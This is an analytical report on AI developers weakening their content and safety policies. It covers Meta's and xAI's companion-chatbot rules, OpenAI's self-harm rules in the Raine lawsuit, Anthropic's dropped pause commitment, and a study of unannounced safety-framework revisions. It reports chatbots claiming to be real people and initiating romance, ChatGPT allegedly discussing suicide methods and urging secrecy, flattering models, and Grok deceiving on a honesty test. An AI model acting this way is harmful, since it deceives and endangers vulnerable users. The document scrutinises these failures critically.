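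Zuckerberg and Musk made similar arguments. Zuckerberg reportedly spoke of choice, and Musk said Grok would allow nudity of "imaginary adult humans", as R-rated films do. This argument has some force for imaginary adults, but it cannot justify Meta's rule on children or Grok's editing of photos whose subjects had no say. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor commenting on Meta's standards, distinguished between a platform that lets users post troubling material and a company whose own product creates it. A company that generates the material cannot defend itself simply by citing its users' right to speak.

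Adults also need to know what they are choosing in order to choose freely. In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old in New Jersey whose mind had not fully recovered from a stroke, exchanged messages with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". Horwitz, who read the full transcript, found that Wongbandue never asked for a romance. The bot said it had feelings for him, told him several times that it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York and died three days later. Meta's standards did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people, and Meta kept its rules on romance with adults after the Reuters report. A rule based on adult choice could allow romance when a user asks for it and still ban a bot from initiating it or claiming to be human.

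Dependence is a harder problem because it can harm adults who know exactly what they are talking to. A defender of adult mode could reply that people are free to take up other habits that may hurt them, which is a fair defense of erotica on request but a weaker one of a character like Ani, whose jealousy makes it unpleasant to leave. OpenAI could allow erotica and still forbid such characters under its existing root rule on real-world ties. With that rule and working age checks, its plan, the only one of the three that never reached users, would have been the most defensible.

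### Signatures, objections and exposure

Of the three companies, Meta had the most formal approval process on paper, but it approved the worst text. Three departments and the chief ethicist signed off on the standards, and the passages on children remained until a reporter asked about them. The approvers either missed these passages or accepted them. No comparable sign-off has been reported for Grok's looser rules. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X never mentioned Grok in the three annual risk reports it produced under European law. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk.

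Objections from staff had mixed results. At Meta, Sinha and Davis apparently got their way on adults and underage characters, but their colleagues lost on parental controls. At xAI, managers seem to have ignored the warnings. OpenAI's critics did better, perhaps because Altman had announced the plan five months earlier, so they could object before anyone had grown used to the feature. They also included investors, whose money OpenAI needed. But OpenAI gave other reasons for the pause, so it is unclear how much the objections influenced it.

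Outside exposure worked best when reporters obtained the rule itself. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages, but Meta kept its written permission for romance with children until Reuters asked about it in August. A company can blame bad behaviour on a bug or hostile users much more easily than it can explain away a sentence its own lawyers approved. Even then, Meta removed only some of what Reuters had flagged. It kept a rule that let chatbots give false medical information, for example, and it declined to release the revised standards.

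At xAI, public criticism led to new restrictions but did not end the problem. A complaint on X about Grok undressing women had more than 27 million views in June 2025, half a year before xAI built the editor into X. After the January scandal xAI began recruiting more safety staff, but in June 2026 Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The next month the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The European Commission's investigation was still open in December. Bad publicity is also a weak deterrent if it brings in new users, as it may have done for Grok.

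Press exposure did more to bring about parental controls at Meta than employees' efforts had. By March 2024, employees had pushed unsuccessfully for an off switch. In October 2025, two months after Reuters published the standards, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their children's one-on-one chats with AI characters, according to Ortutay (2025), in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*.

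## Telling a justified revision from an erosion

A developer that loosens a rule may be correcting a mistake, and the correction may also be good for business. To show that a commercial metric eroded a rule, a critic therefore has to establish four premises:

1. The rule now demands less.
2. Protection fell as a result.
3. A metric or commercial goal caused the change.
4. The developer's stated reasons do not suffice.

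| Premise | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule demands less | Old and new texts side by side, including the authority of each rule | The same duty survives under another heading, with the same authority |
| Protection fell | Later models do worse on the same tests, or more users come to harm | The old rule protected nobody, or a new safeguard does its job |
| A metric or commercial goal caused the change | Drafts, messages or minutes in which staff cite the number | Records of another motive, or a change made in the expectation of losing users |
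| The stated reasons do not suffice | No reason given for this particular rule, or one that the evidence contradicts | Support for the reason from people with no stake in the company |

Outsiders can check the first premise by comparing the two versions of the policy, and a lot of criticism establishes only that premise. The second requires test results or harm figures from before and after the change. The third usually requires internal documents. Timing is weak evidence for it, because OpenAI launches products so often that almost any revision of its Model Spec will come shortly before a launch.

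A company can have both a commercial motive and a good reason for a change, so proving the third premise does not prove the fourth. A useful test is whether the company would have made the same change if it had expected the change to reduce usage.

The test covers only changes to a rule's text. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users does not meet the first premise, because OpenAI left its rule against sycophancy in place.

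### OpenAI's rules on self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. In October they amended their suit to claim that OpenAI had weakened its protections for suicidal users in May 2024 and February 2025 to increase engagement. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that the amendment changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages. The family's lawyers therefore had an incentive to describe the changes starkly, but the policy texts are public, so anyone can compare them.

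| Text | Requests for self-harm content | Users in distress | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | No separate instruction in the passage the family cites | No ranking given |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Never encourage or enable self-harm | Listen, encourage the user to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not change or quit the conversation | The ban is a rule; the support is a default |
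| Model Spec, February 2025 | The same ban, plus a duty to advise immediate help when danger is imminent | Similar support in more detail, and "never change or quit the conversation" | The ban has the highest authority; the support is a user-level default |

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* argues that the 2022 guidelines made ChatGPT refuse "any discussion" of suicide or self-harm. The passage it reproduces is narrower. It tells the model to refuse, with a reply such as "I can't answer that", when a user requests inappropriate content, and it lists self-harm as one kind. A Fortune (2023) report also described the instruction to decline such requests. The instruction clearly covers someone who asks for a method, but someone who writes that life feels meaningless hasn't clearly requested any content. Still, the passage's word "depicts" is broad, and OpenAI may have trained the model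 to refuse in both cases.

In the May 2024 draft, OpenAI told the model to refuse a request for methods and point the user to help. It also gave examples of bad replies to a user who admits to suicidal thoughts, such as saying it feels uncomfortable and changing the subject. The instruction to stay in the conversation therefore seems meant to prevent brush-offs. If the 2022 rule did cover people in distress, the instruction was still a large change, because it required the model to continue where it previously had to stop.

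The February 2025 revision is much weaker evidence of policy relaxation. The family's lawyers treat the absence of self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" as a removal, but the May 2024 draft had no list of that name. In the revision, OpenAI put the ban on encouraging self-harm under "Take extra care in risky situations", alongside its ban on helping with crimes, and gave both the highest level of authority. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the amended suit, claims that OpenAI "downgraded" the self-harm ban. The revision's text contradicts this, and the complaint acknowledges that the ban remained.

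Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told Ostrovsky that OpenAI had given the model contradictory rules by telling it to keep the conversation going but not to enable self-harm. As written, the two rules are compatible. In OpenAI's February 2025 example, the model follows both by refusing to discuss methods and then offering to keep listening. If the rules did conflict, the ban on enabling self-harm would take precedence because it has more authority.

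The two rules may have conflicted in practice. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint cites the GPT-5 system card, in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on tests about self-harm instructions when asked a single question but 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. By telling the model never to leave, OpenAI may have kept vulnerable users in the long conversations where its ban was least reliable.

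### Is it safer to refuse?

A rule of flat refusal makes most sense if talking about suicide is itself dangerous, but research on people suggests it isn't. In 2014 Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, none of which found a significant rise in suicidal thoughts among people asked about them. In a 2005 trial, Gould and colleagues gave more than 2,000 New York high school students a survey with or without questions about suicide. Students who got the questions were no more distressed than students who didn't, and students who had previously attempted suicide seemed, if anything, better off for having answered them.

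A 2020 review by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found, however, that when the media reported how a celebrity had died by suicide, deaths by the same method rose by about 30 percent. The clinical evidence therefore fits both versions of OpenAI's Spec fairly well, since both say the model should let people talk about how they feel but should not describe suicide methods.

None of this research tested a chatbot, and the difference could matter a lot. The students answered a survey once, with adults nearby who could step in. ChatGPT can talk to a teenager alone for hours every night, and the Spec asked it only to recommend help. A crisis counsellor also tries to keep a suicidal caller on the line, but partly to gain time to send someone. OpenAI had adopted the practice of keeping the person talking, but not of sending someone.

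In a study reported by Fortune (2025), a researcher named McBain put questions of varying risk to three chatbots. He was "relatively pleasantly surprised" that they regularly refused the six most dangerous, but ChatGPT consistently answered some less direct questions that he thought should have been a red flag. To find out whether protection had fallen, someone would have to put the same questions to a version of ChatGPT from before May 2024.

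### What the Raine case can establish

According to the complaint, ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam in detail, urged him to hide a sign of his intentions from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note. If the transcripts are accurate, these answers broke the 2024 and 2025 rules as clearly as the 2022 rules, so the model seems more likely to have violated its rules than to have followed a looser one. The family's best argument for the second premise is probably that a rule to end such conversations is easier to enforce, since separate software can cut off a chat even when the model fails.

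It is also unclear how much the new text affected the model. The complaint alleges that the May 2024 Spec "reprogrammed" ChatGPT five days before GPT-4o launched. But OpenAI wrote in that draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of it came from documents already used in training. The instruction to stay in the conversation may therefore have shaped the model before May 2024, or only later.

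The family's lawyers also attribute changes in Adam's usage to the February revision. In January 2025 he had a few dozen chats a day, and 1.6 percent contained self-harm language. By April he had about 300 a day, and 17 percent did. One person's history can't establish that the revision caused these changes, especially when he was becoming more unwell and OpenAI was updating GPT-4o during the same months.

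The alleged motive is that OpenAI came to see refusals as a disruption that weakened users' attachment and shortened their time on the platform. The claim that a metric eroded the rule depends on this allegation. In their account of the rule changes, the lawyers rely on OpenAI's published texts and on timing, and they quote no message or memo in which anyone at OpenAI connects the self-harm wording with usage. Edelson also told Ostrovsky that OpenAI had cut its safety testing to a week because it "wanted to beat Google Gemini". That claim is about competitive pressure on testing, so it doesn't help to show that usage figures shaped the rule.

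OpenAI answered the suit on November 25, 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Carrier Management (2025) reports that ChatGPT referred him to crisis resources and people he trusted. These referrals are evidence against the idea that OpenAI had simply abandoned suicidal users. But they also show that the conversations continued while ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger, and they do not explain why OpenAI changed its rules.

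OpenAI's public explanations at the time do not cover that either. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) justified the February revision by citing customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom. It mentioned feedback on the first version and pilot studies with around 1,000 people, but not self-harm. There was a sound clinical reason for dropping flat refusals, but OpenAI didn't give it there. In August 2025 the company did describe working with more than 90 physicians, but by then it was responding to a crisis.

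No verdict has resolved these questions. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' suit. Families were still pressing their claims in San Francisco on December 1, 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. If the litigation produces drafts of the self-harm rules or messages about them, those documents could settle the question of motive either way.

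On current evidence, OpenAI probably relaxed its rule for users in distress between 2022 and 2024, and it had a defensible reason to do so. It then released a model that could not reliably follow the ban it had kept. Nobody has shown that a usage figure caused either decision.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, raises the opposite difficulty. The commitment clearly weakened, and there is little dispute that the motive was competitive pressure, but no usage metric was involved.

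In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. It made one narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and would then act only in consultation with governments. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic said from October 2024 that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

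Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new condition, under which Anthropic will delay development and deployment "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The older exception depended on a rival behaving badly, whereas the new one applies once Anthropic believes a rival has caught up, however careful that rival is. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's judgment of its own lead.

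Anthropic made its safeguards conditional on rivals' conduct 16 months before the 2026 revision, so critics who say the pause was lost in 2026 date it slightly too late. Each version of the policy widened the exception, which first covered an emergency, then a careless competitor, and then a close competitor. NASA similarly kept raising the limit for acceptable damage to the space shuttle's O-rings, but it did so because earlier flights had survived the damage, whereas Anthropic was responding to its competitors.

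Anthropic argued publicly that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that no company could realistically meet some of the strictest requirements alone, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. In place of the pause, it offered regular public risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals, and outside review in some circumstances.

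This argument is serious, because a pause by one company would do little to reduce the total danger if four others carried on. But most of it was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic already had well-funded rivals and no assurance that they would stop. A promise to pause is mainly useful when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that disadvantage grew. Its best reply is that it had hoped other companies and governments would follow its example, and had since learned that they would not. Anthropic did learn something about politics and competition, but that isn't evidence that the models had become less dangerous than it once feared.

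Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He considers Anthropic the most striking example because it had talked the most about safety. He also blames the companies for the race, because they spent years stalling regulation that would have bound everyone. That criticism fits the industry better than it fits Anthropic, which had endorsed California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Chris Painter, of the evaluator METR, raised a more practical worry, that without a fixed threshold danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

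### Measuring risk against rivals

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with high-risk capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information showing that it has done so. These conditions are a good deal stricter than a clause that depends on whether a company believes it is ahead.

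Williams and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly judge risk relative to their competitors. These six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline, and use a rival's model as the baseline. Other industries don't normally do this. Williams and her colleagues point out that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator that it could cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

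To use such a clause properly, a company has to show that the rival's model has passed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would leave the total risk about the same. All three are hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was unsure whether its own model had crossed a threshold, so it is unlikely to know more about a rival's. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret, and a company that wants to relax its own has an incentive to underestimate theirs.

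The last step depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and one dangerous model is already available. A second adds no risk only if the terrorist knows about the first, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold. The argument that a second model adds no risk is even weaker for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Their example is assistance with suicide attempts. If one popular chatbot handles suicidal users badly, a second that does the same will reach people the first never did.

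Even if each company accurately assesses its own added risk as small, the overall result could be worse, because small increases accumulate across companies just as they do across successive versions of one model. Safeguards could also collapse suddenly if one careless developer gave all the others a reason to relax theirs at once. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because the minimum standard still depends on the least careful company.

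Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the basic idea is intuitively reasonable, since costly safeguards may achieve little if an equally capable model lacks them. They examine what the clauses permit, not a case in which a company used one. A critic who wanted to show that Anthropic's revision reduced protection would have to identify a model that the old policy would have held back and the new one let through. The revision did remove one restraint, because breaking a public promise is embarrassing. A defender might reply, possibly correctly, that a promise the company would have broken under pressure never offered much protection.

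### Signs of learning

Both cases leave at least one premise unresolved, and outsiders will rarely get the internal documents they need. But a developer revising a rule for good reasons can usually act in ways that would be inconvenient for a developer eroding it.

One sign of a justified revision is that the developer stated its reasons in advance. OpenAI did this with its competitor clause, which set conditions for relaxing its rules before it had relaxed any. Anthropic also said in 2024 when it might lower its safeguards, but in 2026 it adopted a broader condition. OpenAI invited two weeks of public comment on the first Model Spec but launched GPT-4o before they ended. The reasons also have to concern the rule being changed. A general commitment to intellectual freedom explains why ChatGPT should discuss controversial politics, but not why it should keep talking to a suicidal teenager.

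A developer should also have evidence that the old rule was too restrictive. In the February 2025 Spec, OpenAI reported that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", which shows little beyond demand for erotica. For self-harm, OpenAI could have published how often ChatGPT turned away people in distress and what happened when it offered support instead. Evidence was harder for Anthropic to get, because no leading developer had paused long enough to show whether a pause does more harm than good.

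If the old rule protected someone, the developer needs a replacement that protects them equally well. By August 2025 OpenAI was using separate software to block answers that broke its self-harm rules, with stronger protections for minors. In principle this software can replace a refusal, since it doesn't rely on the model's judgment late in a long conversation. Anthropic's risk reports are a weaker substitute for a pause. The public may learn from them that a model is dangerous, but a report prevents a launch only if someone with the power to stop it acts on the findings.

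Few revisions name in advance a result that would bring the old rule back. OpenAI could have set a maximum failure rate for long simulated conversations about suicide and promised to end such chats automatically if a model exceeded it. OpenAI's competitor clause doesn't require it to raise safeguards again once the rival improves. Anthropic's new condition is better in one respect, because the duty to delay would return if the company regained a significant lead, though Anthropic would judge that too.

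The most convincing sign of a justified revision is a company's willingness to tighten a rule even when this hurts its metrics, because the company gives something up. OpenAI made GPT-5 less flattering, although it gave paying users their old model back when they complained. Around the time Anthropic weakened its pause commitment, it refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic evidently would accept a loss to keep some of its rules, which counts against the simplest explanation of version 3.0, that the company puts business before safety whenever they conflict. But the refusal also sent its app to the top of Apple's download chart, which may have offset part of the loss.

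## Which way published policies move, and what developers disclose

A critic can show that a rule now demands less simply by comparing its old and new texts. In September 2026, Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared old and new versions of the leading AI developers' safety frameworks. Such a comparison shows whether the rules have become stricter or weaker and how much of the change the companies disclosed, but it can't show why they made the changes.

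Twenty companies have agreed since May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that have done so. Zhu collected every public version of those twelve frameworks and whatever each developer published to explain its revisions. Only seven developers had issued a second labelled version, and from these Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each pair, Zhu traced each commitment in the older text to its counterpart in the newer one and noted any new commitments, which produced 710 entries in total.

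### What counts as a material change

Zhu defines a material change as one that alters at least one of six things: what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the developer, what the developer will disclose, or what must happen in response to a test result. Rewording a sentence without changing its force doesn't count. Firmness ranges from "must" and "will", through "intend to" and "may", to "recommend". If a developer promises tests for several dangers "including" cyberattacks, dropping cyberattacks is material because the promise guaranteed everything it named, but it would not be material if cyberattacks had been listed after "for example".

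Such an edit can look small, as it does in Google DeepMind's framework. In version 2.0, one danger level applied if a model substantially sped up AI progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, of September 2025, which compared progress with "historical rates" instead. By Zhu's rule, the "2x" was only an illustration, so losing it would not matter much, but the fixed baseline was part of the definition. The older text also covered a model that "can" be used this way, while the newer one covers only a model that "has been". On a literal reading, a model now reaches the level only after it has sped up research, when it might be too late to prepare.

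### Weaker promises and new ones

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Such changes were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. Anthropic accounted for the most changes, but the share is still 67 percent without it. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, and excluding them lowers the share to 70 percent.

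That figure excludes new commitments, of which Zhu found 173. If they are counted as improvements, about 250 changes made the frameworks stricter and 230 made them looser. Whether that count is fairer depends on how much the new commitments matter, since a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for the loss of a promise to stop. Developers also tend to start with firm language, and a commitment that already says "will" can become less firm but not more. Weakenings are therefore likely to outnumber strengthenings even if nobody is trying to escape a rule.

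Counting changes also gives trivial and major edits equal weight. Meta's April 2026 revision added 57 commitments and was one of the few in which strengthenings outnumbered weakenings. But Meta also changed its response to a "high" risk rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which probably matters more than most of the additions. It did require strong evidence that the mitigations could withstand attack, and it disclosed the change in its changelog.

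Seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, who looked only at the most important promises, reached a harsher verdict. In July 2026, they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Zhu's texts support the finding for Anthropic and Meta, at least as a description of the commitments' wording.

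### How much the developers disclosed

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of a revision would learn of each change. A change is announced if the account makes clear that this commitment moved and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account points to the commitment, or to a group that contains it, without giving the direction or substance. It is silent if the account doesn't point to it at all. The silent revision rate comes in a strict form, which treats partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which does not:

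strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause, contained 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not mention 27. The strict rate of nondisclosure, which counts partly announced changes as undisclosed, was therefore 67 percent, and the lenient rate, which counts only the unmentioned ones, was 31 percent. Across the eight scored revisions that came with an account of the changes, the rates were 64 percent and 30 percent.

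| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
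| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025 to 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained the end of the pause thoroughly. But Anthropic did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that its commitments on security audits were now in a separate compliance document.

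Anthropic made its most important silent change earlier, in version 2.0 of its policy (October 2024). It replaced its general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found nothing in Anthropic's account that disclosed the change. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training until 2026, and it was the announced removal of that promise that made the news.

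OpenAI's April 2025 revision shows how an accurate announcement can still give the wrong impression. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a "sharper focus" and "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model it judged to be high risk if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, whereas the limit had previously been medium risk. Zhu counted two existing commitments that became stronger and 30 that became weaker. OpenAI's twelve-item changelog openly stated the new clause on competitors, but it did not mention that OpenAI had cut its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" down to an option to use outside testers.

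The most reliable account of a revision is a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu gave redlined revisions a silent rate of zero by definition and checked one of them, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries omitted one and gave no direction for another. The weakness of a redline is that it marks corrected typos and lost safeguards in the same way.

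Developers sometimes edit a policy without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that had been replaced this way. Most of the differences were trivial, but in early 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its framework while keeping the label "version 1.1". The new file no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

### Do developers hide the weakenings?

On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this gap fits decoupling better than structural secrecy. In decoupling, an organisation shows outsiders one thing while doing another. Structural secrecy can explain why a changelog lists themes and misses individual commitments, but not why it misses weakenings more often than strengthenings. Zhu does not infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may just be enthusiastic about the new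 parts.

The case for decoupling is weaker than the 18-point gap suggests. On the lenient reading, the gap shrinks to 3 points, because 33 percent of weakenings and 30 percent of strengthenings were silent. Developers pointed to the affected part of the framework about equally often for weakenings and strengthenings, but they were less likely to make clear that a rule had become weaker than that it had become stronger. That fits Google DeepMind's "sharpened" definitions better than it fits outright concealment.

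Google DeepMind also accounts for much of the gap. Its two revisions contained 23 weakenings, none of which it fully announced. Without those revisions, the figures are 65 percent for weakenings and 59 percent for strengthenings. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven had four or fewer strengthenings, too few for a reliable comparison.

The coding adds more uncertainty. Claude models helped with the first pass and did all of the independent re-coding, and Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the developers in the study. The coders agreed well on what had changed and in which direction. Their agreement on whether a change was announced or only partly announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, and the gap between weakenings and strengthenings depends on that distinction. A review of disputed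 entries cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent, but the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent. The evidence that developers leave most changes unclear is therefore fairly solid, while the evidence that they favour good news is suggestive.

Zhu had no other industry to compare with, so nobody knows whether 64 percent is unusually high. Banks or drug companies might do no better when they revise their policies. The texts also contain no evidence of motive, since nothing in them connects a weakened commitment with usage or revenue. They are safety frameworks, so they cover catastrophic risk rather than flattery or emotional reliance, where commercial metrics could more obviously influence policy.

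### Other people keeping watch

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve developers for the nonprofit SaferAI. They used 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34 percent and the median was 18 percent, so the frameworks that developers later weakened already scored low. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could see how the revisions affected the scores.

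In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in certain cases. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications and "may" notify the police. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its safety decisions, but replaced those names with "appropriate governance function". It had also promised that it "will" update a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough, but changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Outsiders could have checked the earlier commitments by asking whether a particular council had met or an update had appeared, but the new wording leaves them very little to check.

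Stelling and colleagues warned that a public text may not match what a company does. A developer could tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the published version, or drop a commitment because it was badly designed. They praised Anthropic's version 3.0 for its extensive public reasoning, although Zhu counted two-thirds of its changes as silent on the strict reading. These judgments can both be right, since Anthropic explained its main decision well but did not list the other changes. The two studies are not independent, because they cover some of the same revisions and Zhu used SaferAI's examples to calibrate the coding.

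The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, logs individual policy edits as they happen, including unannounced ones, on a public tracker called the AI Policy Watchtower. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed several commitments suggested by the Biden administration from its website, including promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias, according to People of Color in Tech (2025). Anthropic now presents its voluntary commitments as an overview arranged by theme, because the schemes overlap. This is easier to read but makes it harder to check whether a particular promise is still there.

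Tracking changes to a policy's text is not enough, because a company can also reinterpret a rule or ignore it. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) describes examples from the tracker. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, which the Midas Project says should have triggered safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project alleged the release broke California law. OpenAI complied with its rule if its reading is right, but if not, its practice departed from the rule while the text stayed the same, and comparing versions of the policy would not have revealed it.

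In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI justified the release by saying the limit didn't apply to a coding model. According to Zhu's comparison, the limit was still in the framework in December 2025, but by June 2026 xAI had replaced it with general criteria for acceptable risk, without publishing any account of the change. There is no evidence that the earlier release prompted the edit, but the order of events resembles NASA's handling of the O-rings, in which the agency relaxed a limit in practice before relaxing it on paper.

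The Midas Project is an advocacy group that looks for failures, so its cases can't be used to estimate how often developers keep their commitments. They are most useful as leads, which anyone can check against the published texts.

### What the Model Spec's history shows

OpenAI's behaviour specification, the Model Spec, has a better public record than most of the safety frameworks. In February 2025 OpenAI put its source text on GitHub, a site for storing and comparing files, and dedicated it to the public domain. The archive there has every version released since February 12, 2025, but not the first draft of May 2024, which is also public. Anyone can compare two archived versions line by line, so a reader could discover in October 2026 that the rule on side effects had moved from root to user level.

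Readers who rely on OpenAI's summaries learn much less. The company said in 2025 that it would stop writing a blog post for every update, and its release notes usually end with a catch-all line. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that it had removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" and made "a few other small changes and copy edits". A reader has to compare the texts to find out which guidance it removed and whether the other changes were small. Changes that strengthen the policy can be just as hard to spot. OpenAI's list of "other notable changes" included an item on chain-of-command improvements, and the company used that item to announce the section that forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI.

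The archive contains only finished versions, not the drafts, objections or figures that might show why OpenAI chose the wording. Outsiders could not see Meta's content risk standards until somebody leaked them.

When a company keeps its rules private, outsiders can test its models instead. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman that repeatedly checks what models refuse to discuss across more than 400 social issues. It covered models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and detected policy changes that the companies had not announced. Such tests also measure what users actually get. But a model may start answering a question either because someone relaxed a rule or because training moved the model away from a rule that hadn't changed, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

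### Legal duties when a framework changes

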